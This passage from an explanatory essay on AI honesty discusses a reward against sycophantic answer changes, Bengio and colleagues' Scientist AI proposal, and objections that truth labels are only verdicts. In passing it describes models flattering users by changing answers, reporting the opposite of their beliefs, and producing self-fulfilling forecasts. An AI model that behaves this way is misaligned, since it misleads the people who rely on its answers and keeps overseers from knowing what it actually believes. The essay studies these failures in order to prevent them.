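On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. A reward based on the correct answers reduced changed answers by about as much, so using the model's own responses gave most of the benefit of using labels. But three of the five models barely changed on this test, and the method needed about 80 times as much computation as ordinary training on labelled examples.

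This reward can make a model stick to its beliefs under pressure, which is useful against flattery, but it can't correct them. If all 64 responses confidently repeat a myth and predict that everyone will, each scores zero and the model learns nothing. The score is also the same if the model reports the opposite of what it believes in every response, since the pattern of surprise is unchanged. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore rely on the model being mostly honest at the start.

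### Treating claims as evidence

The Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, is meant to estimate the probability of a claim from everything in its data, including the fact that people made the claim (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). It doesn't use verdicts as training targets.

The first step, contextualisation, rewrites the training data so that "*x*" and "someone claimed *x*" are different statements. Measurements, outputs of computations and proven theorems become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said and when. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025.

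Whenever the data record that someone claimed *x*, the model must include the truth of *x* as one possible explanation for the claim. A separate component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be useful explanations because a single fact can account for what many people say in many contexts. If a chemical is poisonous, that helps explain a warning label, a hospital report and a line in a detective novel.

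The model is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a broad prior on the whole dataset. The loss is zero only if the model matches this posterior on every question. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people would repeat the brain claim almost as often if it were false, so its popularity multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.2. Suppose also that scans showing activity throughout the brain are 200 times as likely if the claim is false. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are 1.2/200, so *t* is about 0.006. The model could still estimate that 60% of adults would endorse the claim, but that would answer a different question.

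Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never favours a model because of what happens when people use its predictions. The model learns from a fixed dataset, and later events can enter only a future dataset, as ordinary records. A company couldn't release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that kind of selection favoured the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9 in the earlier example. If announcing a forecast would change the outcome, separate code looks for a self-consistent forecast, one that would still be accurate after it was announced. If there are several, the code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

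Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of this requirement. If two futures are indistinguishable under the prior, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails next year, swapping them throughout must leave the training process unchanged. A reward for making the coin land heads would fail this test, while a reward for matching the posterior would pass.

They use the requirement to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but don't measure either.

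The proposal is a set of requirements, and for contextualisation the paper gives no finished algorithm that meets them. Someone would still have to build software that sorts billions of sentences into facts and claims, then show that a model trained on the sorted sentences distinguishes between the two. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so they have only partly solved the problem of the vault and the diamond.

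### Are truth labels only verdicts?

A critic can object that training a model to report truth still amounts to training it to predict endorsement. People write the "true" labels, and when nobody can check a claim, the label rests only on someone's judgment. A model trained on such labels learns what the labellers would endorse, including any mistakes it can predict, even if the training target is called "truth".

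Defenders of answer keys can reply that some labels depend on the world much more tightly than others. A person types in the result of an election, but anyone who doubts it can check the official count. A useful test is whether people working independently, with different methods, arrive at the same label. They would agree on the driving distance from London to Amsterdam, but often not on whether a research plan is promising. The reply therefore works for checkable questions, but the critic is still right about the rest, where a calibration reward can only score the model against somebody's opinion.

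Methods meant to recover truth from people's verdicts don't take any one person's verdict as the target, and can even select an answer that only one in five people gave. But they recover whatever best explains the pattern of answers, which might be a fact or might be a website that most of the evaluators read. A trainer can test a method by withholding the correct answers to some checkable questions and seeing whether the method finds them. The surprisingly popular rule failed that test with language models. Passing would still be only indirect evidence that a method works on uncheckable questions, because people might share more of their errors on those.

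Bengio and colleagues have the best reply, because their target isn't a verdict on the question. The calculation for the brain claim used people's statements but also accounted for how likely people were to make them if the claim were false, so more endorsements wouldn't necessarily make the claim more probable.

Human verdicts can still enter the data through the choice of what to record as fact. Bengio and colleagues say that the designers of contextualisation may give some scientific statements a factual meaning. If an engineer records "students learn better when taught in their preferred style" as an established result, the model has to assign it a probability of 1, and no later experiment can lower that probability. If the engineer records only that a textbook made the claim, experiments can outweigh it. Treating doubtful cases as claims greatly reduces the damage from such mistakes,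 but somebody still has to decide which cases are doubtful.

A subtler risk is that the model could learn to use "*x* is true" to mean "people generally believe *x*", because a myth's popularity often explains its repetition better than the supposed fact does. The model would then be an evaluation simulator despite the careful labelling of its data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this misreading would fit the data poorly, given the measurements, contradictions and paraphrases it contains. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the model's answers about "*x*" and "someone said *x*".

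For some sentences, the model is right to go back to predicting endorsement. Contextualisation turns "Red is the best colour" into a statement about who said it or who prefers red, because there may be no further fact to estimate. The paper also doesn't guarantee that the model will find the truth about morality, if there is one.

The critic's claim can also be tested by experiment, since a trainer can change the verdicts and the evidence separately. Suppose a model reads a hundred new websites that copy the brain claim from one another. Its estimate of how many people believe the claim should rise, but its estimate of whether the claim is true should hardly change. If it instead reads an unpublished brain scan, only its estimate of whether the claim is true should change. A model whose two estimates always moved together would be predicting endorsement, even if its designers labeled the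 output as truth. A model that passed the test would have shown that it can separate the two, but only for claims where the trainer already knew what the evidence supported.
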